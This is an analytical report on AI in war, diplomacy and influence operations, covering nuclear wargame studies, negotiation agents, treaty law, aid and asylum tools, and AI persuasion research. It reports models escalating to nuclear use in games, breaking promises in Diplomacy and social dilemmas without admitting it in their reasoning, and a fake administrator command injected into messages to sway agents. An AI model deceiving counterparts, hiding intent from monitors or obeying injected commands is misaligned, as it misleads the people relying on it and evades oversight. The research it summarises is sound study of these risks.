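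GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It reached the second level in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. Its opponents were badly prepared for this change. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 regularly threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack just before the game escalated to all-out nuclear war. A leader who relied on a model to forecast an enemy's next move could be misled in the same way.

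Two other experiments measured escalation without counting nuclear use. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 for unlawful targeting in 90 simulated conflicts. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall used ordinary commercial models and did not claim to predict how versions adapted for armed forces would behave.

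In Chupilkin's experiment, a model played the leader of a nuclear-armed power in every scenario and rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100, but Chupilkin never asked it about using nuclear weapons. About 21% of the answers were above 50. Telling the model that its window of opportunity was closing made little difference in most scenarios, whereas deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's game. These results need not conflict, since Chupilkin's model only read about the closing window in a briefing, while Payne's game ended at the deadline and the side that was behind lost.

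### What these games can and cannot show

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. A threat against cities gained much more territory once either side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario the models were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that backing down would look like weakness, so it is not very surprising that no model made a concession. Payne acknowledges that the time limit may not have caused all of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In two of the scenarios with deadlines, the country's survival was at stake.

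The rules of the games did not force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude never chose all-out war. These differences between models are better evidence than the totals, because all the models faced similar rules.

Role-play makes the results harder to interpret. The instructions described one of the two imaginary leaders as "unpredictable" and "dramatic", so a model that talks about using its unpredictable reputation may simply be playing the part well. Payne had the models play both sides and found that their characteristic behaviour persisted, which makes it less likely that the role explains everything. We still don't know what a model would do as an adviser to a real president, when it might be asked to list the risks of a strike rather than to win a game.

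People also behave differently in a game, where nobody dies. Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, and contrasts this with the fact that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. A fairer comparison would be with people who played under the same rules, and they might have used nuclear weapons too. Payne reports that an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

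A newer comparison is less clear. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four exercises that groups of American business students had already done. Three were about international crises and one was about a wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to 16% to 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round.

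This does not show that the models chose badly. The students were not experienced leaders, and a second group of students might have disagreed with the first just as often. The models also explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, which sounds very different from the reasoning of the nuclear rivals in Payne's game. Three of the six models were the same as, or closely related to, those in Payne's game, so the difference may be largely due to the instructions and the available actions.

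Public research on these questions is scarce. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 that directly tested AI on foreign policy or a close substitute. Seven of these used strategy games such as *Diplomacy*. Governments may have better tests that they keep secret, but Pozniak and Sania argue that testing AI on foreign policy is inherently hard because governments hide their intentions, pursue several goals at once, and can never observe what would have happened if they had acted differently.

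Simulations are still useful for disproving guarantees. If a company claims that safety training prevents its model from ever choosing a nuclear strike, a single game in which the model chooses one refutes the claim. But no number of games could show that a model is safe enough to make an irreversible decision, because a model that stayed peaceful in 10,000 games might still behave differently under a deadline nobody had tried. The case for keeping models away from authorisation and launch rests on this limit, not on how often they escalate in games.

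Tests could help governments decide which systems to use for advice and assessment, and under what conditions. Pozniak and Sania recommend testing small, well-defined tasks rather than general foreign policy skill, and comparing people alone, the model alone and the two together. One such task is recognising signs of escalation, with credit for stating uncertainty correctly and avoiding false alarms. A defence ministry could give officers a mixture of simulated attacks and false alarms, with and without the software, and count how many of each they recognised. The ministry would have to invent new false alarms, because a language model's training data probably includes the Petrov incident, in which sunlight on clouds was reported as five missiles.

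## Diplomacy and international organisations

Outside simulated crises, diplomats mostly use language models for paperwork such as summarising drafts, translating and writing speeches, where they can usually correct mistakes. Mistakes become harder to correct as a negotiation approaches a binding commitment, and they may do the most damage when an international organisation uses AI to decide who gets food or protection.

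Suppose an island state is negotiating a tuna treaty with a large fishing nation. The treaty will set how many days a year foreign boats may fish in the island's waters and how much they pay. The island has sent three diplomats and the fishing nation thirty. The treaty will go through preparation, drafting, bargaining, consent and implementation, and AI can be used at each stage.

### Preparation and drafting

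Before the talks, the islanders need to find out what the other side wants. Slunkin (2025) writes in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, that diplomats already use AI to study their counterparts' biographies, prepare briefing books and test their own arguments.

AI is most clearly useful to diplomats when they have more text than anyone can read. The talks on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), a report on a panel discussion. One person reading one comment a minute would need about 23 working weeks to finish. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who worked on the recommendation, told the panel that AI could have mapped each country's position.

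Small delegations may gain the most. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández estimates that three diplomats with well-configured AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, can do work that used to require fifteen. He offers no measurements, but a three-person delegation from a small island state cannot attend six committee meetings at once, and even an imperfect summary of a missed meeting is useful. An agent with access to the ministry's files can also tell a new diplomat what the country said about the last draft, which helps when people change posts every three or four years. AI translation helps too, though Slunkin notes that rarer languages still need closer checking, and the island's own language is probably one of them.

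Some diplomats want to rehearse talks against simulated opponents. Slunkin imagines a program reporting that a package of concessions makes a deal 34% more likely. As with a forecast of war, nobody could check that figure. Negotiators also bluff, so a model trained on the fishing nation's public statements may reproduce its bluffs. Pérez-Hernández makes the more modest claim that a simulation shows how delegations have reacted in similar situations. The islanders could use such a simulation to find objections to prepare for.

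If AI did all the preparation, the islanders could lose control of their aims. The software might recommend the highest total fee, even though the islanders would accept less money to keep boats off a reef. They would also arrive at the talks without the knowledge they need to respond to an unexpected offer.

Small differences in wording matter in diplomatic drafting. Pérez-Hernández explains that "took note of" is neutral, while "welcomed" implies endorsement. A model can follow these conventions and warn diplomats that a sentence contradicts something their government said two months ago. Governments have been drafting with AI for several years. According to Slunkin, Kyrgyzstan's prime minister, Akylbek Japarov, admitted in 2023 that AI had written much of a speech he had just given, and Britain's Foreign Office has a tool that drafts replies about lost passports for officials to edit or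 approve.

An AI model that drafts a treaty alone might remove an ambiguity that both sides need. If the treaty protects "traditional fishing grounds", for example, each government can tell its own fishermen that the phrase favours them. Adding a definition would make the text clearer, but the two sides may then fail to agree.

### Sovereignty, self-determination and authenticity

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs researched AI at the United Nations University before she became New York State's chief AI officer. At a Carnegie Council event in April 2026 she named three principles of multilateral diplomacy, which can serve as tests for any use of AI in it:

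- *Sovereignty* is each country's right to take part freely in the international community and, within international law, to be responsible for what happens inside its borders.
- *Self-determination* means that the country's people are responsible for what happens there.
- *Authenticity* is the degree to which a diplomat genuinely represents the country's values, positions and goals.

An island state that uses a foreign company's model to write its opening speech for a negotiation puts its sovereignty at risk if the company can read its instructions or withdraw the service halfway through the talks. Delcker (2023), in *Where AI Can Replace Diplomats—and Where It Shouldn't*, also warned that companies build their own ideals of good diplomacy into their systems. Many governments share this concern. In September 2026 the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security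 Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*).

An island's self-determination is at risk if its minister lets an AI model choose how many fishing days to sell and voters have no say. If the government wants to protect local boats, but the model adds a paragraph praising open markets to a speech and nobody notices, the speech is inauthentic.

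The test of authenticity can require that the position came from the government and that someone who knows the position checked the text, but not that diplomats wrote the words themselves, because ministers have always had speechwriters. A dictator's ambassador can fail the test of self-determination without using any AI. The three tests are worth keeping separate because they need different remedies. For example, running the model on the ministry's own computers protects sovereignty but does nothing about the paragraph on open markets.

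### Do delegations start to sound alike?

Fournier-Tombs also worries that AI will give different countries the same positions and arguments. As a teacher, she had received essentially the same assignment ten times from students who used AI, with the same arguments and examples in different words. If AI also summarises the speeches it has written, she added, diplomats may stop engaging with each other's arguments.

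Experiments on writing give this worry some support. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, cites two of them. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a language model made people's argumentative essays more alike, and Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), texts that models polished or rephrased became more uniform in every case.

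But the people in these experiments did not represent governments. Diplomats follow instructions from their capitals, many countries already coordinate their positions in regional groups, and UN texts were full of stock phrases long before ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of delegations' speeches before and after they began to use AI. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped write nearly 14% of the text in UN press releases by late 2024. Their estimate shows that UN staff were using AI, but it doesn't measure whether governments' positions had converged.

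Diplomats who use the same AI model may write in a similar style, which does little harm. Similar positions matter more, especially when a small ministry has no settled view and asks the model for one. Suppose that 21 states have to judge whether a tuna stock can survive more fishing. If each state's adviser has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of the 21 will be right about 97% of the time. If all 21 states instead rely on the same model, which is also right 70% of the time, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, although the vote will look unanimous.

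A ministry can reduce this risk by deciding its position before it uses the software. Adapting the model to the ministry's own records might also help, since *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) shows mathematically that personalised models can preserve differences between authors under some conditions. However, the variety people get by prompting a model differently may be superficial, according to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025).

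### Agents that bargain

Researchers have tested AI bargaining mostly with *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta entered its CICERO system in an anonymous online league. Over 40 games it scored more than double the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Delcker reports that only one of 82 players suspected it was a machine.

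CICERO was better at strategy than at dialogue. Experts rated about 10% of its messages as inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game, and the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch questioned how much its dialogue contributed to its success (USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Meta’s algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*). A later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed its results mainly to strategy.

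CICERO needed special training to play the board game Diplomacy, but ordinary language models can now play it too. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises that four models made in eight games each. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2, and it also depended on what the model had promised.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support another player's units |
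|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would most limit their freedom. But some of these failures were probably mistakes, because a promise counted as broken whenever a model failed to act on it, and the models often got the game's complicated support orders wrong. Better training in the rules would fix these mistakes but not deliberate lies, though a partner loses territory either way.

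In a second experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Inserting a fake administrator command in a message shifted the other players' attitudes more than twice as far as the most effective of these tactics. All six opponents were copies of one small model, so the figures may not hold for other models, and a human diplomat would presumably ignore the command. But if a government lets an AI agent read the other side's messages, the other side could slip instructions into them.

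*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured promise-breaking in simpler games. In one, each player takes up to five fish from a lake, which collapses if the total is too high. The model saw every player's announcement, including one made in its own name, and then chose in private. On average, nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Most of them usually did so without mentioning in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so a monitor that searches the reasoning for such admissions would miss many cases.

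That rate doesn't predict how often an AI diplomat would cheat. The experimenters wrote the announcements, each game lasted one round, and breaking a promise carried no penalty. The islanders and the fishing nation will deal with each other for decades, so both have a reason to keep their word.

An agreement can also fail when everyone means to keep it. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), AI agents bargained over tariffs and market shares for six imaginary countries, and a simulation then calculated the deals' effects on each economy. An exporter that promised more than it could produce delivered less than it had promised. An ordinary language model reached agreement 75% of the time but scored 57.1 out of 100 on an index of economic health, compared with 68.8 for an agent that learned from the results of its earlier deals. In the tuna talks, an agent that is good at reaching agreements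 might sell more fishing days than the stock can sustain.

The simulation also included harm to countries outside the deal. If an importer buys half its machinery from A and half from B, and then promises A 70%, B's share falls to 30% even though B took no part in the talks. The index is artificial, and Kong and colleagues do not present it as a forecast of real economies.

Both experiments suggest that agents could widen the gap between rich and poor states. Duffy and colleagues found that larger models generally played better. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2 against 29.4 for the weakest model, but it cost $250 to test, compared with $15 for one of the small models. The adaptive trade agent also benefited from experience, and the fishing nation's ministry has records of many more negotiations than the island's. So AI may help the islanders keep up with the paperwork but still leave them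 worse off when their agent bargains with the fishing nation's.

### Should the other side know?

Negotiators already hide much from each other, including their lowest acceptable price and their psychological profiles of the other side. If an island state's negotiator uses AI to prepare an offer to a fishing nation but decides herself whether to make it, the offer is hers, and the fishing nation has no more right to know about the software than about her speechwriter.

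If an AI agent conducts a negotiation itself, hiding this wrongs the person on the other side, even if the final deal is fair. Suppose an island state's negotiator is exchanging messages with someone she takes for a fishing nation's chief negotiator, and admits that her government will fall without a deal. She is taking a risk on a person, who might go easy on her or remember the favour in five years. An agent could test a thousand replies against her admission before it answered. She might have kept quiet if she had known she was talking to an agent, and hiding it took that choice away from her.

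A harder case is an official who receives suggestions from software through an earpiece during talks. The software is only an adviser if the official sometimes rejects its suggestions. If the official repeats every one, the software is in effect negotiating, and the other side should know. The other side cannot tell which is happening, so the two governments would have to agree on a rule before the talks and rely largely on trusting each other to follow it.

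### Consent to a treaty

A treaty between two states binds neither until both have consented to it, however they negotiated it. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A negotiator normally needs *full powers*, a document in which the state names a person to represent it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. Some treaties bind a state as soon as its representative signs, while others require *ratification*, a later act by which the state confirms its consent, usually after a vote in parliament. If someone without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

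Under these rules an AI agent cannot commit a state, because only a person can hold full powers. But states could change the rules. Under a 2005 UN convention on electronic contracts, a contract between companies can be valid even if automated systems concluded it and no person reviewed it. A government could likewise announce that it will honour whatever its agent accepts.

There are good reasons not to let an AI agent commit a state to a treaty that no person has read. A company can often pay to get out of a contract it dislikes, but a treaty may bind millions of people and several later governments. They are entitled to an explanation from someone who understood the terms and could have refused them. *AI and the future of IR* argues that AI systems lack the "reflexive autonomy" needed to bear duties. If this is right, an agent can only pass on a promise that a person has made, and no one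 can really make that promise without reading the terms.

States can still use software to apply treaty terms they have already accepted. Under the tuna treaty, for example, software could close the fishery as soon as the catch reaches the 40,000-tonne limit the governments chose. But if the software set a new limit every year, the governments would be delegating part of their consent to it.

Human consent is a weak safeguard if officials don't read the text. A foreign minister who signs an AI-drafted annex without checking it usually binds the state to any mistakes in it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invalidate its consent because of an error only in narrow circumstances, and not if the state's own conduct contributed to the error.

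### Peace talks and monitoring

International organisations have used AI to consult people whom peace talks usually leave out. In 2020 the office of the UN envoy for Yemen consulted hundreds of Yemenis online about a ceasefire, the political process and humanitarian problems. They answered anonymously through software called Remesh, according to *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025). The UN ran similar dialogues in Libya in 2020 and 2021, and the Finnish peace foundation CMI ran others in Sudan and Yemen. AI can moderate such discussions, interview participants, or group and summarise their answers.

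The summary needs the most care. If 460 of 500 participants want an immediate ceasefire, but 40 people from a besieged town say they need a supply route first, the software could correctly report 92% support without telling the mediator about the problem most likely to wreck the ceasefire. Fournier-Tombs's essay *An Ethical Grey Zone* (Carnegie Council, 2024) warns that AI summaries can misrepresent what people said. Participants should therefore see the summary before the mediator relies on it, and be able to have a person correct it. People who lack internet access or fear government surveillance need another way to take part. Wählisch and Kufus recommend combining AI with human facilitators.

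AI should not stand in for people who can be consulted directly. Fournier-Tombs worked on a United Nations University experiment in which AI characters represented a refugee and a combatant from the border between Sudan and Chad (Columbia SIPA's *AI Agents in Global Governance*). Such characters might help train aid workers, but using them instead of consulting refugees would fail the test of self-determination, because refugees cannot instruct, correct or dismiss the characters.

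AI can help check that parties keep to a treaty or ceasefire. The Vienna-based organisation that monitors nuclear tests has a good procedure for this. Its software uses data from sensors around the world to list possible events, and analysts review the lists before the organisation publishes a final bulletin. Member states can get the underlying data, and the test-ban treaty leaves it to them to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

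Ceasefires are hard to monitor with AI because the cause of an explosion matters as much as its location. Software may detect twelve explosions near a village without identifying them as mine clearance. Before 2022, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe recorded explosions in eastern Ukraine with cameras and drones, and generally did not say which side had broken the ceasefire. Before naming a culprit, a monitoring body should show the accused side the evidence and hear its reply. Otherwise a software error could give the other side an excuse to resume fighting.

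### Aid, asylum and courts

In 2022 the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed ten principles for using AI ethically. Among other things, the agencies should keep humans in charge, tell people when AI has informed a decision about their rights or benefits, and give them access to the reasons. The UN is largely immune from national courts, so outsiders cannot easily enforce these principles, and people depend on the agencies' own appeal procedures.

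AI can help decide who receives aid when nobody has a good list of the poor. During the pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite images and phone records to choose recipients for emergency payments. Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this method missed fewer poor people than choosing by district would have, but more than a full household register would have. That makes a strong case for using the method in an emergency and building a register afterwards.

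When an algorithm decides who receives aid, the people it misses need a way to challenge the result. Jordan's cash-transfer programme, which the World Bank helps fund, has ranked families with a formula of 57 indicators, including electricity use. Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that such indicators can mislead, for instance because old appliances push up a poor family's bill. A family that learns only its score won't know to point out that its refrigerator is old. It needs to know which facts counted against it, and to reach an official who can change the decision within days, because it needs food while it waits.

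A mistake in an asylum case can be fatal. The British Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, and reported in 2025 that the tool saved 23 minutes per case. However, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. If a summary leaves out that the police came back to an applicant's house, the caseworker may conclude that the danger has passed. Applicants should receive the transcript and the summary, and governments should not deport them until a person has heard their appeal. The UN refugee agency, which decides some claims itself, already lets rejected applicants appeal to a different officer. AI should not score whether an applicant is telling the truth, because the applicant would have no practical way to challenge the score.

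AI can search and translate evidence in international courts, and the prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court uses it for such work. Using AI to reach verdicts is harder to justify. The court's judges must give reasons for their verdicts, and appeal judges examine those reasons. A language model can write a convincing judgment for either side, and the reasons it gives may not reflect what produced the result. Appeal judges could then uphold a conviction without examining its real basis.

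For a small dispute about money, the parties could reasonably accept an AI decision because it is quick and cheap, as long as either can then ask for a full human hearing. Both should choose this freely. A group of islanders, for example, could not do so if a fishing nation made it a condition of their treaty.

### Where to set limits

Alexis Crews, a fellow at the organisation All Tech Is Human, told the Carnegie Council event that multilateral bodies should require disclosure whenever AI helps draft a political speech. This is probably too broad, because delegates will learn to ignore the label if nearly every speech carries one. Disclosure matters more when an AI agent is negotiating, when software has summarised people's views, and when AI has informed a decision about somebody's rights or benefits. Labels should also indicate how far people can trust the output. For example, the United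 Nations' machine-made transcript *Committee on Information, 48th Session* (2026) carries a notice that it may contain errors and is not an official record.

Crews also wants a group of people to review AI-assisted texts before publication. Like people who review military targets, these reviewers need time, knowledge and the original material. Knowledge may be the scarcest of these. Digital Watch reports that only 26% of 5,000 public servants surveyed said they understood their own country's ethical frameworks for AI. An aid agency could plant errors in its AI summaries and count how many its staff catch, as an army could with target recommendations.

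No AI agent should make a binding commitment alone. Both sides should agree before the talks that an agent's offers are drafts, which lapse unless a named official with the necessary authority adopts them. If a hidden command in a message then tricks an island state's agent into selling 10,000 days of tuna fishing, officials can let the sale lapse, and the state loses only an afternoon of negotiation.

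An AI system should give a verdict only if people can appeal to a human who will examine the original evidence before the verdict causes irreversible harm. This rules out AI verdicts at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, because its judgments are final.

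## Influence, surveillance and economic pressure short of war

In peacetime, governments try to influence foreign voters, spy on people abroad and put pressure on foreign economies. Strategists call this competition between ordinary diplomacy and war the "gray zone". Negotiators know that the other side wants something from them and can refuse an offer, but a voter who reads a local news site secretly run by a foreign government doesn't know who is trying to persuade her or why.

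### What replaces the rules of war

International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and its rules would produce strange results outside it. The principle of distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians, but civilians are the audience for almost everything a state publishes abroad, so a similar rule for information would forbid honest broadcasts as well as forged ones. The principle of proportionality would permit a lie about a foreign election if those telling it expected it to do more good than harm.

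Other principles fit these activities better. States must respect each other's sovereignty, and the related principle of non-intervention forbids them to coerce each other over matters each may decide for itself, such as who governs it. Human rights law protects people's privacy, free expression and right to vote. There is also a moral objection to manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing their judgement, for instance by deceiving them, instead of giving them reasons.

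The rule of non-intervention applies more clearly to threats than to deception. If a state threatens to cut off its neighbour's gas unless the neighbour changes its government, that is coercion. If it runs a thousand fake accounts that praise the neighbour's opposition, it has made no threat, and lawyers disagree about whether this counts as coercion. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) argues that disinformation about elections can undermine both the target state's right to non-intervention and its people's right to take part freely in elections. A simpler objection to the fake accounts is that they manipulate voters, who are weighing the opinions of people who don't exist.

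### Walzer's spheres

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that each area of life has its own standards. In a hostile review for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin summarised the theory as holding that a society should distribute medicine according to need, punishment according to desert and university places according to talent, and that success in one sphere must not bring power in another. For example, a rich man may own a yacht but may not buy votes. George Pullman, who made railway carriages, broke this rule when he built a town around his factory and tried to control his workers' lives as well as their work. *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* (Knoll, 2019) interprets the theory as a defence of equal freedom from domination.

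Walzer took the standards from a society's shared understandings. Dworkin objected that people argue about justice because they don't share those understandings. Americans disagree, for example, about whether money spent on political advertising belongs to the sphere of property, speech or elections. Mullenix (1984) added in *The Limits of Complex Equality* that the theory has no clear method for settling such conflicts.

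Both objections apply more strongly to relations between states. The United States and Iran have no shared understanding of what sanctions are for. Walzer accepted that a caste system is just in a society whose traditions support it, and by the same reasoning covert propaganda would be acceptable if every government came to regard it as normal.

### Plummer's lists

In *Operating AI in the Gray Zone* (2025), Morgan Plummer applies Walzer's idea to AI. Plummer, a former American defence official who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the trouble with AI in the gray zone is that it is "too portable". Software that finds warships for a missile can be adapted to find voters or dissidents. He sets a separate standard for each kind of state power.

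| Power | Standard | A use that fits | A use that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic | Persuade, but respect the other side's freedom to choose | Understanding another government's thinking | Exploiting a diplomat's psychological weaknesses |
| Military | Necessity and proportionality | More accurate targeting, with accountable people | Controlling the population at home |
| Informational | Truth, accountability and freedom of thought | Faster intelligence analysis | Automated covert influence campaigns |
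| Economic | Fairness, consent and transparency | Tracing illicit money | Manipulating markets to coerce |

He then sorts uses of AI into three lists, which he says are not exhaustive:

- *Forbidden:* large-scale deception campaigns, including deepfakes, invented people and AI-amplified propaganda; interference in another state's democratic processes; and surveillance of civilians outside conflict zones.
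- *Restricted:* predicting an adversary's wartime decisions, enforcing sanctions, and automatically detecting disinformation campaigns. These uses need oversight, a limited scope and records that policymakers can audit.
- *Permitted:* early warning of threats, protection of critical infrastructure, and detection of foreign disinformation.

Plummer proposes these as American policy, to be set by executive order or statute, so they don't require Iran's agreement. That avoids part of Dworkin's objection. Plummer still needs to justify choosing truth as the standard for information, since governments have run covert propaganda for centuries. He argues, mostly on practical grounds, that deception reduces the United States' legitimacy and encourages others to deceive too.

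### Four test cases

Deepfakes of foreign leaders and officials are the easiest case to judge. In 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that it calls Dark Clark. Its operators spread fake audio of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians, according to 24 часа's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of an NBC News report. During protests in Bolivia they released another fake, in which a water company official said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it publicly.

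Plummer's ban covers such campaigns, but it applies only to large-scale deception. A single fake call from a president to a neighbour's defence minister during a crisis could do more damage than a thousand fake videos. A better rule would forbid any fake meant to convince someone that a leader said something they did not, however few people hear it. Satire and labelled translations in a leader's synthetic voice would remain legal.

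None of the lists includes profiling a negotiator's weaknesses, although Plummer condemns it in his text. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes Chinese use of AI to build profiles of American lawmakers, which might help later espionage or influence campaigns. Diplomats have always studied their counterparts, so a ban on all profiling would not work. A better test is whether the information concerns the interests the negotiator represents. If she used to work for a conservation group, an offer to protect a reef may appeal to her and may also be good for her country. Her gambling debts are useful only for pressuring her to give way for reasons unrelated to her country, so collecting information about them belongs on the forbidden list.

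Sanctions enforcement is on the restricted list, and the main danger is mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 payments break sanctions. Software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 999 lawful payments. Only about 8% of the payments it stops will be illegal, and some of the others may be for medicine. A bank or ministry should therefore tell people why it has stopped their money and have an official review the case quickly.

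Another problem is that Plummer's economic standard, taken literally, condemns the sanctions he wants AI to enforce, because no state consents to sanctions against it. International law is more lenient. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the principle of non-intervention. The better distinction is between open and secret pressure. A government under public sanctions knows who imposed them and usually what would end them, and it can argue its case. If software secretly drives down the price of its currency, the government lacks that knowledge and cannot argue its case. Open sanctions can still be unjust, and a government that uses AI to close every loophole should check again whether the harm to ordinary people is proportionate.

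Detecting foreign propaganda is on both the restricted and the permitted list. Both can be right, depending on what the software looks for and what officials do with the results. In June 2026 OpenAI said that accounts linked to China had spread claims that data centres raise American families' electricity bills. HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) notes that Americans were already arguing about this. A detector that looked for this claim would flag thousands of real Americans. Looking for fake identities and coordinated posting would avoid that, and governments could use such a detector fairly freely. Restrictions should begin when officials want to remove posts or keep files on the people who wrote them.

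Tools for political manipulation can also be disguised as tools for detecting it. A company in Istanbul sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections that was presented as a tool against disinformation, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Its operators also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

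Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group. The table shows what made models more persuasive.

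| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
| Extra training for persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a government doesn't need the best model to run an influence campaign. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

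Personal information made little difference, which is somewhat reassuring for the negotiator. But the models had only details such as participants' age, politics and stated views. The experiments did not test the effect of secrets that someone could use for blackmail.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. AI versions that used facts changed opinions the most but raised signing the least. The effect on signing was concentrated among people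 who already sympathised with the cause.

If these effects held outside the laboratory, 1,000 conversations would produce about 200 extra signatures. The experiments show that AI can persuade people who are listening, but getting 1,000 strangers to talk to a machine about politics for seven minutes would be difficult. The participants were paid to do this, and the experiments don't show how a foreign government would get people to take part. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and in a real campaign the other side would be trying to persuade the same people.

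### What influence operations have achieved

Most public evidence about real operations comes from AI companies that caught people misusing their models. The companies rate each operation's reach on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. The table combines cases from Anthropic's report and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation | What it produced | Category |
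|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency, for paying clients | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| The election platform in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts, and voter targeting in all 222 constituencies | Two |
| A Russian campaign promoting a false think tank | Social media posts, and an index of "sovereignty" that flattered Russia | Low three |
| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station and local news outlets | Four |

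Anthropic found that most of the content attracted little or no real engagement. State media reached the most people. In the Central African Republic, AI helped one person run a busy newsroom, but the newsroom reached its audience through an FM transmitter. Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in real outlets, but the articles often drew few reactions.

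AI is becoming more common in influence operations. The European Union's diplomatic service counted 540 incidents of information manipulation in 2025, and 147 of them involved AI, three times as many as in the previous year (LB.ua's *Європейська служба зовнішніх дій виявила торік сотні випадків інформаційних маніпуляцій* (2026)). Some of that increase may reflect better detection.

None of these figures shows whether anyone changed their mind. The Breakout Scale measures how far content travels, and nobody seems to have surveyed the radio station's listeners. Companies also see only the operations that use their own models, and the ones they never catch may be more effective. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question.

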